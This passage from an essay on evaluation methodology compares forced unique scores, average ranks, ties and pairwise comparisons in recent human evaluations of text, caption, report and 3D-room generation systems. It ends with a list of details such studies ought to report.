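Those 15 scores bunch together near the top, which the unique-score rule prevents. The bunching is the main finding, and a forced ranking would have hidden it by putting some models near the bottom of the scale. Rusia and colleagues instead measured another quality, how much designs for the same description differed from one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.59 for pairs of models and 0.76 for pairs of a model and a human. They learned something new about the models this way, whereas forcing raters to separate 15 acceptable designs would mostly have spread out the scores.

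### What other recent studies chose

Researchers who introduce a new generation system often compare systems automatically on many inputs, then ask a smaller number of people which outputs they prefer, mainly to confirm that the new system wins. Some use human judgements in ways that support more precise claims than unique scores do.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only average ranks in *EvidFuse*. Their program writes reports that combine text and charts, and evaluators ranked its reports against those of three other methods on six qualities. The researchers chose ranking for much the same reasons as Ma and colleagues, and also because scores for reports on very different topics are hard to compare.

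An average rank is harder to mistake for a level of quality than an average of unique scores. In the main human evaluation, EvidFuse had an average rank of 1.00 for how well text and charts matched in reports on data from the website Our World in Data, which means it came first every time. Even this, the best possible rank, doesn't show whether the text and charts matched well or only better than in the other reports. Lin and colleagues conclude that EvidFuse gives readers high-quality charts, but the ranks only support a comparison with the other three methods.

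Average ranks also let readers check the arithmetic, since the ranks of four systems must add up to 10. In a second human evaluation, which used a smaller underlying model, five of the 18 rows of results don't add up to 10. Another eleven rows contain the same four numbers as a table in which Lin and colleagues compare EvidFuse with two cut-down versions of itself. Different systems are very unlikely to produce identical results so often, so one of the tables probably contains copied figures. The second evaluation shouldn't count as evidence until the researchers correct it. Unique scores from 1 to 10 allow only a looser check, because their total can vary.

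Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) allowed ties in *One Reference or Many?*. They trained image-captioning models in several ways, and five annotators ranked four captions for each of 50 images. The model trained on one caption per image had an average rank of 2.68, and the model trained on five separate captions had 2.64. If ties had been banned, a reader would have had to guess whether that small difference meant anything.

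In Chitale and colleagues' pairwise comparisons of the two models, the one trained on five captions won 31.2% and lost 30.4%, and annotators called the other 38.4% ties. The researchers can therefore say that people found the two models about equally good, which they could not have shown with a forced ranking.

Chitale and colleagues also had annotators rank machine-written peer reviews of research papers by one stated criterion, how many of the human reviewers' points each covered. The winning model had an average rank of 1.70 out of 4. It also wrote the longest reviews, averaging 705 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 435 to 594 for the others, and longer reviews have room for more points. The ranking supports a claim about coverage, but they acknowledge that they didn't test how useful the reviews would be to authors.

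In their study of furnished virtual rooms, Gu and colleagues had 90 people rate rooms, 30 for each of three qualities, and another 60 choose between pairs. Their program came first in both formats. Nobody did both tasks, so this agreement can't come from people repeating their earlier answers.

People preferred the rooms made by the researchers' program in 76 of 81 comparisons with the other systems, and rated those rooms 6.7 for realism on a scale converted to run from 1 to 10. The comparisons showed that the rooms were much better than the alternatives, and the ratings showed that they were still far from perfect.

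However, each of those 81 comparisons is the majority verdict of about ten votes on the same two rooms. A system that won every comparison by six votes to four would have the same perfect record as one that won them all unanimously. The order of the bottom two systems is also less certain than it looks from their final scores. LayoutVLM beat Holodeck in 15 comparisons, lost 11 and tied one, which could easily happen by chance. Holodeck's fall from second place in one format to last in the other therefore rests partly on a weak result.

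### What a study with unique scores should report

Ma and colleagues describe their scoring instructions in detail. To judge how strong the resulting ranking is, a reader would also need to know:

- how many groups each student scored, how many papers these covered, and whether several students scored the same paper;
- how often each system beat each of the others, which would show whether most students preferred AutoPage to Gemini;
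- whether the confidence intervals allow for students who scored many groups and papers that appeared more than once;
- who gave the 5-point ratings, how many pages they rated, and whether they had already ranked the same pages;
- whether the study hid the systems' names and shuffled the pages;
- which underlying model AutoPage used.

Researchers could also keep the ranking and add a box for students to tick when they thought two neighbouring pages were equal. If students often ticked it for Gemini's and Grok's pages, the 0.80-point gap between them would deserve much less attention.

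Publishing the individual scores would let readers answer several of these questions. Each row would need only a student code, the paper, the system, the page's position on the screen and the score. A study with 200 groups of eight pages would produce 1,600 rows, few enough to release with the source code. Other researchers could then calculate win rates and intervals, and check whether leaving out one system changes the order of the others.
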